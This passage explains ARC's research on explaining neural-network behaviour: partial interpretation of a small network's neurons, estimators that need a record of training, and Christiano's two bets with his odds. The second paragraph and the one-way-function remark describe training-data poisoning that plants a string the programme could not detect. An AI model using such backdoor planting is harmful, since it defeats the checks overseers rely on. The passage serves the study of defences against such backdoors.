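In the largest of these networks, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons approximately do. Several of them track the largest number so far with one position left out. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to separate this way, and small errors in the description add up. ARC would regard an estimate that performed as well as sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

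Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for trained or adversarially chosen networks will need a record of how the weights were produced. The laboratory can supply this record for an honestly trained network, but if the training data was poisoned, the attacker has part of the record.

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, describes the programme as two bets: that every surprising result of a computation has an explanation (which he thinks very likely), and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the result (which he puts below 50%). One-way functions, such as the step from x₀ to y, are designed to make the second bet fail. A string planted this way would not refute Christiano's hope, which concerns what gradient descent finds on its own, but the programme's guarantees could not cover it even if the programme succeeded. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching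 its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.
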